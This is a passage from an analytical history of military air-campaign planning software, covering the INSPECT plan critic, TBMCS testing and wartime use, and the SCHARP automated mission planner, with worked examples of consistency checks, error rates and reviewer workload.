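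Consistency checking was attractive because the officers already did it themselves. They often visited other Air Force groups to teach strategies-to-tasks, knew which mistakes beginners made and were confident they could explain them. They therefore chose the task partly because they could explain what they knew, not because inconsistencies did the most harm. A check against the rules of engagement would have come closer to preventing attacks on forbidden targets, but the officers passed over it because they lacked the data.

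They also asked that INSPECT present its results as suggestions instead of verdicts, explain each problem, and propose a fix.

### Six types of fault and three grades of alert

A planner ran INSPECT after entering objectives in the editor. The program compared the plan with a library of common mistakes, including these:

| Fault | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| An objective has no parent, or nothing beneath it | It serves no stated purpose, or nobody has worked out how to achieve it |
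| No objective covers one of the basic tenets of air power, such as protecting the force | The planners have forgotten a whole function |
| An objective has too many parents | The parents are too general, or the planner used links to show importance |
| The required order of objectives is contradictory | No schedule can satisfy the plan |
| No available aircraft suits an objective | Nobody can fly the missions |
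| An objective is narrower than one of its own sub-objectives | The planner has divided it the wrong way around |

The check on the tenets of air power brought back a little of the doctrine that the officers had wanted to avoid. This was manageable because the program only had to detect whether the plan contained an objective of each kind, while people still judged whether each objective was adequate.

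INSPECT listed the problems it found under three headings familiar to Air Force pilots. A WARNING needed immediate attention, a NOTE was not critical, and a CAUTION fell in between. The planner could select an item to read the explanation and the suggested fixes.

### A contradiction among three objectives

An invented example shows how a contradiction in the order can escape a careful reader. A plan contains these objectives:

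- A: destroy the early-warning radars in the west. This must precede B, so that the missile crews get no warning.
- B: destroy the missile launch sites in the west. This must precede C, because the missiles can reach the forward air base.
- C: move tankers to the forward air base. This must precede A, because the attack aircraft cannot reach the radars without refueling.

Each requirement makes sense, and three different officers may have written them. If *t* is the time at which an objective begins, they amount to

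*t*(A) < *t*(B), *t*(B) < *t*(C) and *t*(C) < *t*(A).

The first two inequalities together give *t*(A) < *t*(C), which contradicts the last. No schedule can satisfy all three.

Any two of the requirements are compatible, so a reader who checks them in pairs will find no error. A plan with 1,000 objectives has 499,500 pairs but about 166 million groups of three, and a loop can involve more than three objectives.

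A program doesn't need to examine all those groups. One standard method repeatedly crosses off any objective that doesn't have to follow another one still on the list. If objectives remain but none can be crossed off, they contain a loop. For example, if the plan also requires aircraft to photograph the radars before A, the program crosses off the photographs first. It can't cross off anything else, because A must follow C, B must follow A, and C must follow B.

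The program alerts an officer to the conflict but can't determine which requirement to drop. The officer has to choose among options such as refueling the attack aircraft from a more distant base, hitting the radars with long-range missiles, or accepting some risk to the tankers.

### Faults in every plan the experts wrote

The Checkmate officers had suggested these types of fault because they expected novices to commit them. But INSPECT found such faults in every plan the officers themselves had written. Valente and colleagues report that the errors were unintentional and would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

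The size of the plans explains much of this. A campaign plan typically had hundreds or thousands of nodes. If an expert makes a mistake in only one node out of 200, the chance that a plan with *n* nodes contains at least one mistake is

1 − 0.995ⁿ.

For 300 nodes this is about 78%, and for 1,000 nodes it is more than 99%, so even a very careful planner would produce a faulty plan almost every time. The result suggests that a document this long needs to be checked even when experts write it, not that the officers were careless.

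The finding is weaker evidence of how much INSPECT improved plans. The developers do not report how many plans they tested, how many faults each contained or how many were serious enough for a WARNING. They thank five officers as the experts they worked with most closely, so the sample may have been small. A fault could be anything from a surplus link between two objectives to a contradiction that would have stopped the campaign.

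They also give no rate of false alarms. The officers evidently accepted some of the reports as real errors, but a planner may have intended an objective to have many parents. There was also no controlled comparison between planners who used INSPECT and planners who asked a colleague to read the plan. Without one, it is hard to say whether the errors would have survived until the campaign, because the staff would have gone over the plan again when they chose targets and aircraft.

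Still, it makes sense to catch such errors early, because one misplaced objective near the top of a plan can lead to dozens of unnecessary missions further down. Correcting a sentence takes less work than rewriting those missions.

### What the checks left out

ISI later sorted the criteria that planners and logistics experts had suggested for judging air campaign plans. Blythe and Gil, in *A Problem-Solving Method for Plan Evaluation and Critiquing*, count 22:

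| What the criterion examines | Number |
|---|---|
| The content of a single objective | 9 |
| The resources for a single task | 6 |
| The links between objectives | 4 |
| The composition of the plan as a whole | 3 |
| The resources for the plan as a whole | 0 |

If a force has 40 suitable fighters and two objectives on the same day need 30 each, checking each task separately would pass both, even though together they need 60. SRI's planner had a similar gap.

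A thesis project addressed this kind of problem one stage closer to the air tasking order, when planners have matched aircraft with targets and a program has actual numbers to add up. The project produced a Microsoft Access program that compared the master air attack plan with the campaign's goals and constraints, both while the staff was writing the plan and afterward. The combat plans staff of Central Command's air forces validated the program at an exercise in February 1997.

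A consistent plan can still fail when the enemy does something unexpected, but the enemy is harder to represent. ISI also studied 62 criteria for judging Army battle plans and found that its general method could not express 18 of them. Eleven of those dealt with the enemy, including risk and deception, and five required reasoning about terrain and position.

A consistent plan can also rest on a false fact, and no consistency check would have caught the wrong location of the Belgrade target.

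Blythe and Gil could not write general rules for qualities such as balance and robustness, which they found either hard to define or too specific to one field.

### How planners judge robustness

Klein Associates, a company that studies how experts make decisions, looked at robustness from the planners' point of view. Its researchers noted that software can quickly generate a detailed plan that experts then reject, because experts judge plans by operational rather than computational standards. They wanted to identify those standards and build them into planning software.

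Klein Associates used cognitive task analysis, a set of techniques for finding out what experts notice and worry about as they work. Its researchers observed joint military exercises, interviewed planners in depth and ran a simulation exercise with planning staff at the Pentagon. They asked how an experienced planner recognizes a good plan, which is a broader question than the one ISI had asked its officers about which mistakes people make, and harder to turn into a program.

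The study led to the Bed-Down Critic. "Bed-down" is the military term for placing aircraft and their crews at bases. While a planner was still working, the program flagged possible problems and vulnerable assumptions and summarized aspects of the plan's quality.

Basing is a sensible place to look for fragile plans. A plan that puts every tanker at one airfield can pass INSPECT's consistency checks if every objective has a parent, the order is free of loops and each aircraft suits its task. An experienced planner would ask what happens if a missile closes the runway. An automated critic can flag the assumption that the runway will stay open each time it appears, but the planner still has to judge whether the risk is acceptable, given the enemy's missiles, the other bases and how much the commander stands to lose.

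### Letting officers add their own checks

A plan-checking program finds only the kinds of error covered by its library, and each new war brings kinds that the library lacks. The library will always be out of date if every addition needs a programmer. ISI therefore built a tool for adding checks. An officer answered a few questions about a new check, and the tool identified its type and prompted for the missing details.

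*On the Role of Humans in Enterprise Control Systems*, by Valente, Blythe and colleagues, describes a small trial of the tool at Fort Leavenworth, an Army base in Kansas. Four officers trained for a day, and then each tried to add four checks to a program that critiques battle plans, two checks with the tool and two without it. Half of the officers used the tool first, so that practice would not favor either method. With the tool, they added more checks, worked faster and made fewer errors. A fifth officer, who had no programming experience and had seen only a 45-minute demonstration, added two checks in a comparable time.

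The developers call these results preliminary, which is fair for a trial of five people. The trial also gave the officers the checks to add, so it tested whether they could enter a rule, which is easier than noticing during a campaign that one is missing.

### The case for and against review by exception

The main argument for review by exception is that people get tired. William Swartout, one of INSPECT's developers, argued in a position statement for the University of Edinburgh's *International Workshop on Knowledge-Based Planning for Coalition Forces* (1999) that tired people can easily make disastrous mistakes, and that those mistakes are harder to find in a large plan. A program checks every objective equally thoroughly, however many there are.

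Swartout also reported that ISI had extended INSPECT to look for conflicts between separate teams' plans, such as those for attacks and for support. Neither team sees such a conflict in its own part of the plan. The gap between the Army and Air Force staffs in northern Iraq was this kind of problem, but a program could have found it only if both staffs had entered their flights.

The argument against these programs is that people may stop reading the parts of a plan that the program has not flagged. In a simple model, a plan contains 20 faults. The program finds all 12 that are structural but none of the 8 that are factual, such as a wrong location. A person reading without the program finds 40% of each kind.

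| Method | Structural faults left | Factual faults left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads without the critic | 7.2 | 4.8 | 12 |
| The critic runs, and the person reads as carefully as before | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| The critic runs, and the person finds half as many factual faults | 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| The critic runs, and the person reads only flagged items | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| The critic runs, and the person uses the time saved to find 60% of factual faults | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

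A reviewer who reads only the critic's flags still misses fewer faults in total than one who works without the critic. But the reviewer misses more factual faults, eight instead of 4.8, and those are the most likely to send a bomb to the wrong building. A headquarters that counted only the total would conclude that review had improved.

The last row is the best case for review by exception. It depends on someone deciding in advance that the staff will use the hours saved to compare targets with independent sources. If the staff instead uses the critic to shorten the review, the result will be closer to the row above.

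None of the papers on INSPECT reports a test of whether planners neglected items the program did not flag. The researchers could easily have run one by planting known factual errors in exercise plans and comparing how many the officers found with and without INSPECT. Until somebody does this with real planners, the danger of such neglect is plausible but its size is unknown.

Critics may also make users overconfident. A critic checks a plan only against a list of criteria, but an officer who sees no warnings may take that as approval of the whole plan. Blythe and Gil suggest that users could have more confidence in a plan after a thorough critic has checked it, which is reasonable for the faults the critic covers.

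Planners can also learn to clear warnings without fixing the plan. When the program warns that an objective has no parent, the quickest way to remove the warning is to attach the objective to the nearest plausible parent. The plan then contains a false reason for the mission, which is worse for a later reviewer than no reason. INSPECT's developers left the final decision to the planner, which protected good plans from bad advice but did not prevent this.

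### INSPECT's path toward TBMCS

The EXPECT project, the ISI group that developed INSPECT's underlying software, lists demonstrations of INSPECT in June 1996 and, for the JFACC program, in January 1997, followed by an Air Force exercise in 1998. According to *An Air Campaign Planning Evaluation Aid*, a web page by ISI's IKCAP research group, ISI then received money to move the technology into the Joint Defense Planner, which the developers expected to become an integral part of TBMCS.

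The planner itself made progress. *Information Systems Operational Expertise* (2002), a report to the Air Force by the contractor C3I Associates, covers work on the "Joint Defensive Planner", almost certainly the same program. In August 2001 it was being prepared for the tests required before TBMCS version 1.1 could be fielded. The contractor had trouble getting users to take part because they were busy with exercises and operations.

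C3I Associates describe this work without mentioning INSPECT, so it is unclear whether INSPECT was still part of the planner by then. The planner dealt with defense against aircraft and missiles, but the first versions of INSPECT could check only attack objectives. ISI would have had to add new objectives and checks for INSPECT to be of much use there. There is no clear evidence that air operations centers ever used INSPECT as part of TBMCS.

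## TBMCS: testing, fielding and use in Afghanistan and Iraq

The Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS), which ISI hoped would one day include INSPECT, became the standard American software for building air tasking orders. It automated only the assembly of the order. People chose the missions, and the software stored them, ran some checks, put them into the required format and sent them out.

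The Air Force started the program in the mid-1990s because users wanted a more streamlined process than the one they used in the Gulf War. Collens (2005), in *Theater Battle Management Core System*, reports that the system had 76 applications, 64 direct connections to outside systems and more than five million lines of code. About 90% of the system came from the government or from companies other than Lockheed Martin, the lead contractor.

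A staff that lets software assemble its orders has to trust the software. Like the orders, the TBMCS code was too long for anyone to read in full. Its five million lines would take 58 days to read at one line per second without a break, so the Air Force had to judge the system by testing it.

### CTAPS and the system that replaced it

TBMCS combined three older systems. The Contingency Theater Automated Planning System (CTAPS) built air tasking orders, a second system helped air bases manage their flying, and a third handled intelligence. CTAPS was unfinished, and months after Lockheed Martin won the TBMCS contract, the government told the company to repair and field it first. According to Collens, this work used up 70% of the TBMCS budget and put the program three years behind schedule.

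Because TBMCS counted as a modernization of existing systems, the Air Force wrote neither a new statement of requirements nor a description of how a headquarters would use it. The unwritten rule was that TBMCS should perform at least as well as the systems it replaced.

Staff at the air operations center used TBMCS to prepare the tasking order and the airspace control order. Air bases had their own version, which received the order, picked out the missions that concerned them and helped schedule aircraft and crews. *Global Command and Control System*, the Pentagon test office's entry on the software for fiscal year 2003, lists all Navy aircraft carriers and command ships among the places that were to have TBMCS. In 1991 the carriers had no terminals, and the fastest way to deliver the order was to fly a copy out.

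### What the software checked and what planners decided

*Theater Battle Management Core Systems (TBMCS)*, the test office's entry for fiscal year 2007, lists airspace deconfliction among the system's applications. A program can do this by treating each piece of reserved airspace as a block with an area, a lowest and highest altitude, and a start and end time. Two blocks conflict only if they overlap in area, altitude and time. Suppose the tanker MULE 11 has an orbit between 22,000 and 25,000 feet from 09:30 to 11:30, and a drone has the same area between 20,000 and 23,000 feet from 11:00. They conflict between 22,000 and 23,000 feet for half an hour. A person could easily miss this in a long list, but a program can find it with a few comparisons.

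Other software prevented some faults. Planners were beginning to use a companion program, the Master Air Attack Plan Toolkit, which showed which weapons each type of aircraft could carry. Jensen, Stottler and colleagues built a simplified version for trainees, described in *Supplementing Classroom Training with a Distributed Refresher Intelligent Tutoring System* (2003). Once a trainee had chosen a weapon load, the menu offered only available aircraft that could carry it, and then only the bases that had those aircraft. Such a menu keeps a planner from accidentally assigning a weapon to an aircraft that cannot carry it. But if the underlying table wrongly omits an aircraft, the planner never sees that option and has no reason to look for it.

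In trials, the toolkit cut the time needed to produce an attack plan by 30%. Planners still made the important decisions, which cannot be settled from a menu. Jensen and colleagues give the example of a choice between a nearby group of mostly low-priority targets and a distant group of high-priority ones. Before choosing, the planner has to ask whether missile sites lie along the route to the distant group, whether another wave should destroy those sites first, and whether later attacks depend on the distant targets.

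A separate targeting team supplied the target list, with exact aim points, desired effects and suggested weapons. The attack planner then chose the aircraft, base and time. This division saves work, but it gives the planner little reason to question an aim point. Reviewers had accepted the location of the Belgrade target in much the same way in 1999.

Instructors found that trainees made several kinds of mistake even with the toolkit. A program could find some of them more easily than others:

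| Trainees' mistake | What a program would need to find it |
|---|---|
| Forgetting a tanker | The route, and the aircraft's range with its weapons |
| Forgetting to suppress enemy air defenses | A current map of missile sites |
| Giving aircraft too many missions | The number of aircraft and the time each needs between flights |
| Ignoring new information from intelligence or the Army | The information itself, and some way to tell which missions it affects |

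These are mistakes by students, so they show what kinds of error beginners make but not how often errors reached crews in wartime.

Jensen and colleagues' training program also graded the finished plans. It marked each planning principle with a check mark, a red X or, for a comment that made no judgment, a question mark. Trainees could then revise the plan and resubmit it. The program was thus a plan critic, but it had an advantage over INSPECT because instructors had helped write both the exercise and the standard for judging the answers, and no such standard exists in a war.

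### How two databases could produce one inconsistent entry

TBMCS had two main databases, one for air operations and one for intelligence. Collens reports that they followed different standards and were updated at different intervals. *Theater Battle Management Core Systems (TBMCS) Lessons Learned/Best Practices* (Zaharee, 2002), a paper from the Air Force's Electronic Systems Center, which managed the program, praises the system's common database design. The design was meant to give every application access to the same data, but Collens's later account suggests that the program had not fully achieved this.

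An invented example shows what could go wrong. At 09:00 an analyst sees in a new photograph that the eastern tank at a fuel depot has already burned, and changes the aim point in the intelligence database to the western tank. The operations database is not updated until noon. At 10:00 a planner creates the mission for HERON 21 from the operations database and gets the coordinates of the eastern tank. A colleague writes the target description from the intelligence database, so it describes the western tank. Both records are well formed and match their sources.

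If the software stores the mission with a link to the target record, the noon update also changes the mission's coordinates. If it stores a copy of the coordinates instead, the update corrects only the target record, and the mission's coordinates stay wrong.

The delay also determines how many records disagree at any moment. If analysts change *r* target records per hour and the other database receives updates every *T* hours, the average number of records that disagree is

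*r* × *T* / 2.

With two changes an hour and an update every six hours, an average of six records are out of date, rising to about twelve just before an update. Hourly updates would reduce the average to one. Six records may be a tiny share of a large database, but because they were changed recently, they are more likely than most to concern targets that planners are working on.

Faster updates do not fix errors that arise because the databases use different standards. Suppose one database stores positions to the nearest second and the other to the nearest tenth of a minute. A tenth of a minute of latitude is about 185 meters, so rounding can move a point north or south by up to 93 meters. That error is small enough for finding an airfield but too large for aiming at a single fuel tank.

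A program could compare the databases and report every difference, but many of these would be changes that the next update was about to copy. Reporting only the differences that remained after one update would remove most false alarms. In the fuel depot example, though, the warning would then come after noon, perhaps after HERON 21 had taken off.

Collens presents the databases as an integration problem but gives no example of a wrong entry that they caused, so it is unclear how often this happened in real orders. The number of copies kept growing. By 2007 TBMCS, which held secret data, was also linked to the system that managed airlift missions, which held unclassified data. The Pentagon's test office wanted further testing to make sure the link kept the two sets of records synchronized.

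### A failed test, a suspended test and a pass

The Air Force's leaders wanted the first official test of TBMCS to measure only how mature the system was. Both the Air Force and Lockheed Martin knew it was not ready, but users were pressing for it. The joint test community insisted on a pass-or-fail test, and TBMCS failed it in March 1999.

The Air Force then set a new baseline for the software and accepted closer supervision by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. It also stopped running different stages of testing at the same time. Lockheed Martin had been connecting parts of the system while the government was testing it, so neither could be sure which version a result applied to. In September 1999 the users cut the list of required functions for TBMCS to five.

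The second test began in January 2000, but officials suspended it when another serious problem appeared. The program's chief engineer took charge of the technical work and, with Lockheed Martin's help, developed performance tests that simulated the pace of a real headquarters. TBMCS had to pass these before official testing could resume. It passed the official test in July 2000, and a joint board approved it for use that October.

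The software had improved between the failure and the pass, but the standard had also dropped. Collens acknowledges that pressure to field TBMCS in effect forced a relaxation of the test criteria. This may have been sensible, since a staff can manage without some functions if the software reliably produces an order. But a pass on five functions is little evidence of how well the others worked, and Collens does not list the five.

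Collens blames the trouble mainly on vague requirements and on making Lockheed Martin responsible for a system whose parts it mostly did not control. *Theater Battle Management Core System, Systems Engineering Case Study* (2005), a longer Air Force report, reaches the same conclusion. The diversion to CTAPS may have mattered just as much, because a program that has lost three years and most of its money is likely to test too little even if its requirements are clear. Collens also had a stake in the matter, because his employer, MITRE, had written the technical document that partly substituted for the missing description of how a headquarters would use TBMCS, although he criticizes the resulting design as too general.

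### Why the faults appeared only at full pace

Lockheed Martin's own tests had involved far fewer simultaneous users than a real headquarters. The company also had not run the system's overlapping processes together, although a real staff works on several days' orders at once using the same databases. Collens calls the failure to test them together beforehand a major mistake. He does not describe the fault that stopped the second test, but says earlier tests had missed it because nobody had run TBMCS at a true operational pace.

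Slowdowns are one kind of fault that depends on pace. Suppose a database can answer 100 requests per minute and requests arrive at random. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average response time, in seconds, as

60 / (100 − λ),

where λ is the number of requests per minute.

| Requests per minute | Average response time |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 seconds |
| 80 | 3 seconds |
| 95 | 12 seconds |
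| 99 | 60 seconds |

A tester who doubles the load from 25 requests to 50 will hardly notice a difference, but increasing it from 95 to 99 makes users wait five times as long. Results from a lightly loaded system are therefore almost useless for predicting how a nearly full one will perform.

Users working at the same time can also erase each other's changes. Suppose an attack planner and a tanker planner both open the same mission record. The attack planner changes the time on target and saves the record. The tanker planner, whose copy still shows the old time, then changes the refueling altitude and saves the whole record. The attack planner's change disappears without an error message. Database software can prevent this, but a tester working alone would not find out whether it does. Ten users form 45 pairs who could overwrite each other's changes, and 200 users form 19,900.

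The connections to other systems were a third weakness. Lockheed Martin could not test them live at its plant, so it fed each one known inputs and checked for the expected outputs. Real systems also send messages late, twice or in the wrong order. Even rare failures add up across 64 connections. If each had a 99% chance of working all day, independently of the others, the chance that all of them worked would be

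0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53.

On nearly half of all days, then, at least one connection would fail.

Later versions had similar problems:

| Fiscal year | Version | Problem found by testers | Test office's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1.1.2 | Slow responses linked to the intelligence server | Not effective and not suitable |
| 2005 | 1.1.3 | Nine significant problems in links with other systems | Effective and suitable, with exceptions, after repairs |
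| 2007 | 1.1.3 with updates | Slowdowns that nobody had explained | Effective and suitable, with exceptions |

The 2003 slowdown recurred when a test squadron reran the software under automated conditions, which suggests that it was not specific to one test. *Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS)*, the test office's entry for 2005, reports that retesting confirmed all nine repairs. Two years later, the test office was still urging the Air Force to install measuring instruments on the network and servers so that engineers could find the cause of the slowdowns.

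A slow system can also make an order worse even if it produces no wrong entries. If each search takes a minute, officers will run fewer searches before the deadline, and optional checks are the easiest to skip.

### Installation and training before September 2001

When the joint board approved TBMCS, Lockheed Martin (2000) quoted the Air Force's program director, Colonel David Chaffee, as saying that users at demonstrations had been "genuinely excited" to get it. Many of the students whom Zaharee's office then surveyed arrived believing that TBMCS was unstable and hard to use, and some were hostile. Zaharee calls the belief a misconception, but within the previous two years the system had failed one test and a second had been suspended.

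The office had planned 107 training modules of 500 pages each, or 53,500 pages for a full set. Its table put the cost of printing everything for 2,700 students at $17.7 million. Two of the table's three lines do not match the figures used to calculate them, and correct multiplication gives about $10.2 million. The office moved the course to the web partly because of the larger figure.

Web training went badly at first. Connections from distant bases often timed out, local security rules blocked some servers, and students complained that they were scrolling through text instead of using the software. The office added practical exercises led by instructors. Its teams trained about 800 of the expected 5,000 users at 21 locations and relied on those trainees to teach the rest.

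The course assumed at least a year's experience with the older systems. About 64% of the operators at the headquarters level had less than that, and only 13% clearly met the requirement. Test scores rose substantially after the course, so students learned facts about the software. But those without the required experience often did not understand how information moved between the teams in an air operations center or how their job fitted in. This matters for review because an operator who does not know where a coordinate came from cannot tell when two apparently separate sources are the same.

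### The first weeks over Afghanistan

Technicians finished installing the first version of TBMCS only days before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States began its air campaign in Afghanistan on 7 October. The air operations center at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia used TBMCS to analyze targets, plan airspace, assign missions and track them as they were flown. Some staff were still learning the software while they produced orders, and units supporting the campaign asked for more training. The program office sent experts to help operators at their desks.

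The low number of flights must have made this easier. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said on 1 November that coalition forces had flown over 2,000 sorties since 7 October, or about 80 a day, compared with an average of 2,847 a day in 1991. If Rumsfeld's figure covers all the flights in the order, and each sortie had its own entry, one person could have read a day's entries in 40 minutes at 30 seconds each. Comparing all 3,160 pairs of entries at one second each would have taken another 53 minutes.

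An officer could thus have read the whole order for an average day in those first weeks, but would not have learned from it what the crews ended up attacking, because the center increasingly directed aircraft to targets that appeared after takeoff. According to Kometer, commanders were at first reluctant to intervene in missions under way, then found that they needed the center for some urgent targets. They also learned to act faster by delegating decisions.

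This changed the pilot's role as a reviewer. Kometer describes how crews had once done everything themselves, from finding a target to attacking it and judging the result. Now people elsewhere often did the earlier steps, and the crew only attacked. A pilot who receives coordinates from the center may lack the independent evidence that comes from searching for a target and identifying it. Without that evidence, the pilot can check only whether the coordinates are plausible and whether the weapon suits the target.

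Several experienced officers helped offset the inexperience of others. David Deptula, the chief attack planner in 1991, was a brigadier general by 2001 and directed the air operations center for part of the Afghan campaign. Major Mark Cline led the team that wrote the master air attack plan in both Afghanistan and Iraq. Such officers remember past mistakes, but a headquarters loses that knowledge when they leave.

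### More users over Iraq

The system carried a heavier load during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In *Air battle management system honored*, an Air Force news article, Paone quotes the program manager, Major John Shafer, as saying that TBMCS ran at 150% of its intended capacity and exceeded expectations. The intended capacity must have been a planning estimate rather than a physical limit, because a system that receives requests 50% faster than it can process them falls further behind every minute. TBMCS could evidently handle more than its designers had promised, although Shafer was describing his own program when it received an award.

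The test office, which had no such interest, also reported that versions 1.1 and 1.1.1 were working well in the field in 2003. But the command responsible for Iraq and Afghanistan had kept changing the software in its air operations center. When testers examined the center's equipment in May 2003, they spent much of their effort establishing which programs it contained and whether those programs worked together. A test of a standard version is weaker evidence of how well the system works at a headquarters that uses a different combination of programs.

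More than 1,000 people used web browsers to get information from TBMCS during the invasion, and they could sort and select the data as they liked. Previously, each would have needed a specially configured computer and formal training. The browser features were an early step in a long modernization. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, later described an overhaul due for completion by March 2015.

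Easier access gave many more people a chance to notice mistakes. A tanker planner could look at all the refueling times together, and an officer at a distant headquarters could look up a single mission. But most people open a database to find something they need, and each may assume that somebody else has checked the rest. Many of the new users also no longer needed formal training, so they were less likely to recognize a wrong entry.

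Live data also made it harder to be sure that everyone had seen the same plan. Unlike a printed order, a mission in a database can change while people are discussing it. One person may read it at 08:00 and another at 08:10, after a change, and each may believe that the other has seen the same version. Staff can avoid this by numbering each version and recording which one an officer approved. A commander's approval covers only what the plan contained at that moment, and without such a record staff may not be able to tell later what that was.

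At the bases, software that extracted a unit's own missions saved squadrons from searching a long document and reduced the risk that they would overlook one. But a crew that reads only the extract sees its own refueling time and may not see the tanker's entry, which may list a different time. A useful extract would include every entry the mission depends on, including those of other units.

### What the test results leave unmeasured

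A rating of "effective and suitable" means that users could do their work with the software and that it was reliable and easy enough to maintain. The rating does not measure how often the orders contained errors. The test office's entries for 2003, 2005 and 2007 report faults in the software but not how many missions had a wrong time, tanker or target, and neither does Collens.

Software that works correctly can still send out a wrong order. If a planner enters 24,000 feet for a tanker that will be at 20,000, TBMCS may store, format and transmit that altitude correctly, and the testers would record a success. Conversely, a slow server may frustrate users without causing any mistakes in the order.

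The Air Force could have measured one kind of error with fairly little effort by comparing the missions in the approved attack plan with those in the published order. After the Gulf War, the survey team had to do this by hand, using pencil drafts and worksheets, and found a mismatch in one of the two attacks it traced. If both documents were on a computer, a program could match them by mission number in seconds.

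If a checker compares *n* randomly chosen entries and finds no mistakes, the true error rate *p* could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. This limit comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For 2,000 entries without a mistake, the limit is 1.5 errors per 1,000, so a similar order the next day could still contain three. To show that the rate was below one in 20,000, the Air Force would have needed about 60,000 entries without a mistake, or 30 large orders of 2,000 entries each.

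The comparison would also have to separate mistakes from deliberate changes. If the weather changes after the commander has approved the plan, the staff may move a target, and the two documents will then differ for a good reason. If officers record who changed each mission and why, a reviewer needs to examine only the unexplained differences. Otherwise, the reviewer has to call the planners, who by then are working on another day's order.

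## Software that composes missions: RSPACE and Kessel Run

TBMCS left the choice of missions to people. Around 2015 DARPA returned to the idea of automating that choice in its Resilient Synchronized Planning and Assessment for the Contested Environment (RSPACE) program. Under RSPACE, the Kestrel Institute, a computer science research center in California, built SCHARP, a planner that takes a list of targets and decides which aircraft will attack each one and when. KRADOS, the suite of programs with which the Air Force began to replace TBMCS, automates less. According to its users, it connects planners' choices with one another and turns them into an order.

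DARPA wanted RSPACE to reduce workload and also to let several smaller staffs share the planning, with one planning strikes, for example, and another planning tankers. In AFCEA's *DARPA Offers Advanced Planning System to the Air Force*, RSPACE's manager, Craig Lawrence, explains that Air Force leaders saw the air operations center as a single point of failure, with up to a couple of thousand people in one place. An attack or a loss of communications could stop the planning.

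### SCHARP's inputs

Becker, Fitzpatrick and Smith, in *SCHARP Scenario Planning Algorithms*, list what the planner needs before it can start: the air bases, the fuel capacity and consumption of each aircraft type, the combinations of weapons each type can carry, and the places where tankers and patrols may orbit. Each squadron has a "unit contract", which states how many sorties it can fly in each part of the day. The target list gives every target a priority, a location and a recommended weapon. Requests for patrols and other missions without a fixed target come from the air operations directive or from the user.

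SCHARP therefore does not check the targets or their coordinates. People choose the targets, with one exception. If an aircraft has fuel and weapons left after its assigned targets, the program may add "secondary or opportunistic" ones to the route. A commander who has approved a target list with a cut line would want to know whether those extra targets come from above or below the line.

SCHARP's developers say it can compute an order with hundreds of missions and packages in seconds. A person would need five hours to read 600 missions at 30 seconds per entry, the rate assumed for the 1991 order. If the staff generated ten versions to compare, reading them all would take 50 hours.

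### How the planner builds a strike package

SCHARP works through the target list in order of priority, one task at a time. A task is usually one target but can be a cluster of several. For each task the planner goes through these steps:

1. It asks the software module for every strike squadron for a candidate mission, which the developers call a bid.
2. Each module looks for a period with enough unused sorties, finds the route that spends the least time in the battle area, selects weapons and calculates fuel. It then reserves the aircraft. A module that can't do all this returns an empty bid.
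3. The planner compares the bids by a measure the user has chosen, such as the shortest mission, the most damage or the fewest weapons.
4. If the route passes enemy missile sites or airfields, the planner requests jamming aircraft or fighter escorts. If the aircraft need more fuel, it requests a tanker.
5. If some aim points remain, it adds more strike missions, which join the first one at the edge of the battle area and follow the same route.
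6. If every step succeeds, the package enters the plan. Otherwise the planner cancels all the reservations and marks the task as failed.

The planner drops a whole cluster of targets if it cannot plan strikes on all of them, even if it could cover three out of four. A missing tanker always makes the package fail, but the user can set a preference that lets packages fly without jamming aircraft or escorts. That setting could matter more than any entry in the finished order, and a reviewer who read only the missions might not notice it.

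SCHARP requests escorts for the first strike mission and does not request more when other missions join the package. Becker and colleagues say the planner assumes the original escorts will be enough. They may be, but an officer should review any package that has grown.

### Patrols, escorts and tankers

In orbit missions, such as fighter patrols and those flown by radar aircraft and tankers, aircraft wait in a set place for a set time. For these missions, SCHARP usually accepts the first workable bid without collecting the rest. An officer who asks why one squadron got a patrol and not another may find only that its module submitted the first workable bid. SIPE-2 could provide a better explanation in the 1990s because it linked each action in a plan to a higher goal.

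An escort has to fly the same route as the strike aircraft inside the battle area, so its module plans only the routes to and from that area. If the escort cannot reach the meeting point in time, its module returns an empty bid. Even a workable escort may delay the strike, in which case the planner recalculates the times.

SCHARP estimates the day's demand for fuel at the start and places tankers to meet it. Each refueling area can hold up to four orbits at different altitudes. When a strike later needs fuel, the planner looks for a tanker already in the right area with the right equipment, enough fuel and enough time. It will not send up another tanker, because each tanker squadron's module has no information about which tankers the other squadrons have placed in the area. A strike can therefore fail for lack of fuel while a usable tanker is still on the ground.

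### How one change spreads through a plan

A hypothetical morning of missions shows how these rules interact. The target list contains a bridge, a fuel depot and a radio station, in that order of priority, each with two aim points. Base North can fly four F-16 sorties and Base South two F-15E sorties, and each aircraft can hit one aim point. Only the depot is near a missile site, so only that attack needs jamming aircraft. The tanker MULE 11 can give 30,000 pounds of fuel and takes ten minutes to refuel a pair of aircraft. The user has asked for the shortest missions.

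After SCHARP has produced a plan, an analyst adds two aim points to the bridge, and a planner runs the program again.

| Flight | First plan | Plan after the change |
|---|---|---|
| HERON 11, two F-16s | Takes 10,000 pounds at 09:30, attacks the bridge at 10:10 | Takes 10,000 pounds at 09:30, attacks the bridge at 10:20 |
| LINNET 41, two jamming aircraft | Takes 8,000 pounds at 09:50, escorts HERON 21 | No mission |
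| HERON 21, two F-16s | Takes 10,000 pounds at 10:00, attacks the depot at 10:40 | Takes 10,000 pounds at 09:40, attacks the bridge at 10:20 |
| OSPREY 31, two F-15Es | Attacks the radio station at 11:15 without refueling | No change |
| MULE 11, tanker | Gives 28,000 pounds | Gives 20,000 pounds |

The bridge now needs four aircraft. HERON 21 has the shortest additional mission, so it joins HERON 11, which waits ten minutes while the second pair refuels. Only the F-15Es are left for the depot. They would need 16,000 pounds of fuel to attack it, but MULE 11 has 10,000 left, so SCHARP marks the depot as failed and assigns no jamming aircraft. It then moves on to the radio station, which the F-15Es can reach without a tanker.

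The analyst changed one target, and four of the five entries are different. The program has already rechecked the fuel, the times and the number of sorties, so a person gains little by doing those sums again. The questions left for a reviewer concern things outside SCHARP's data:

- Are the two new aim points correct, and are they worth the loss of the depot?
- Does anyone depend on the bridge being down at 10:10, or on the depot burning by 10:45?
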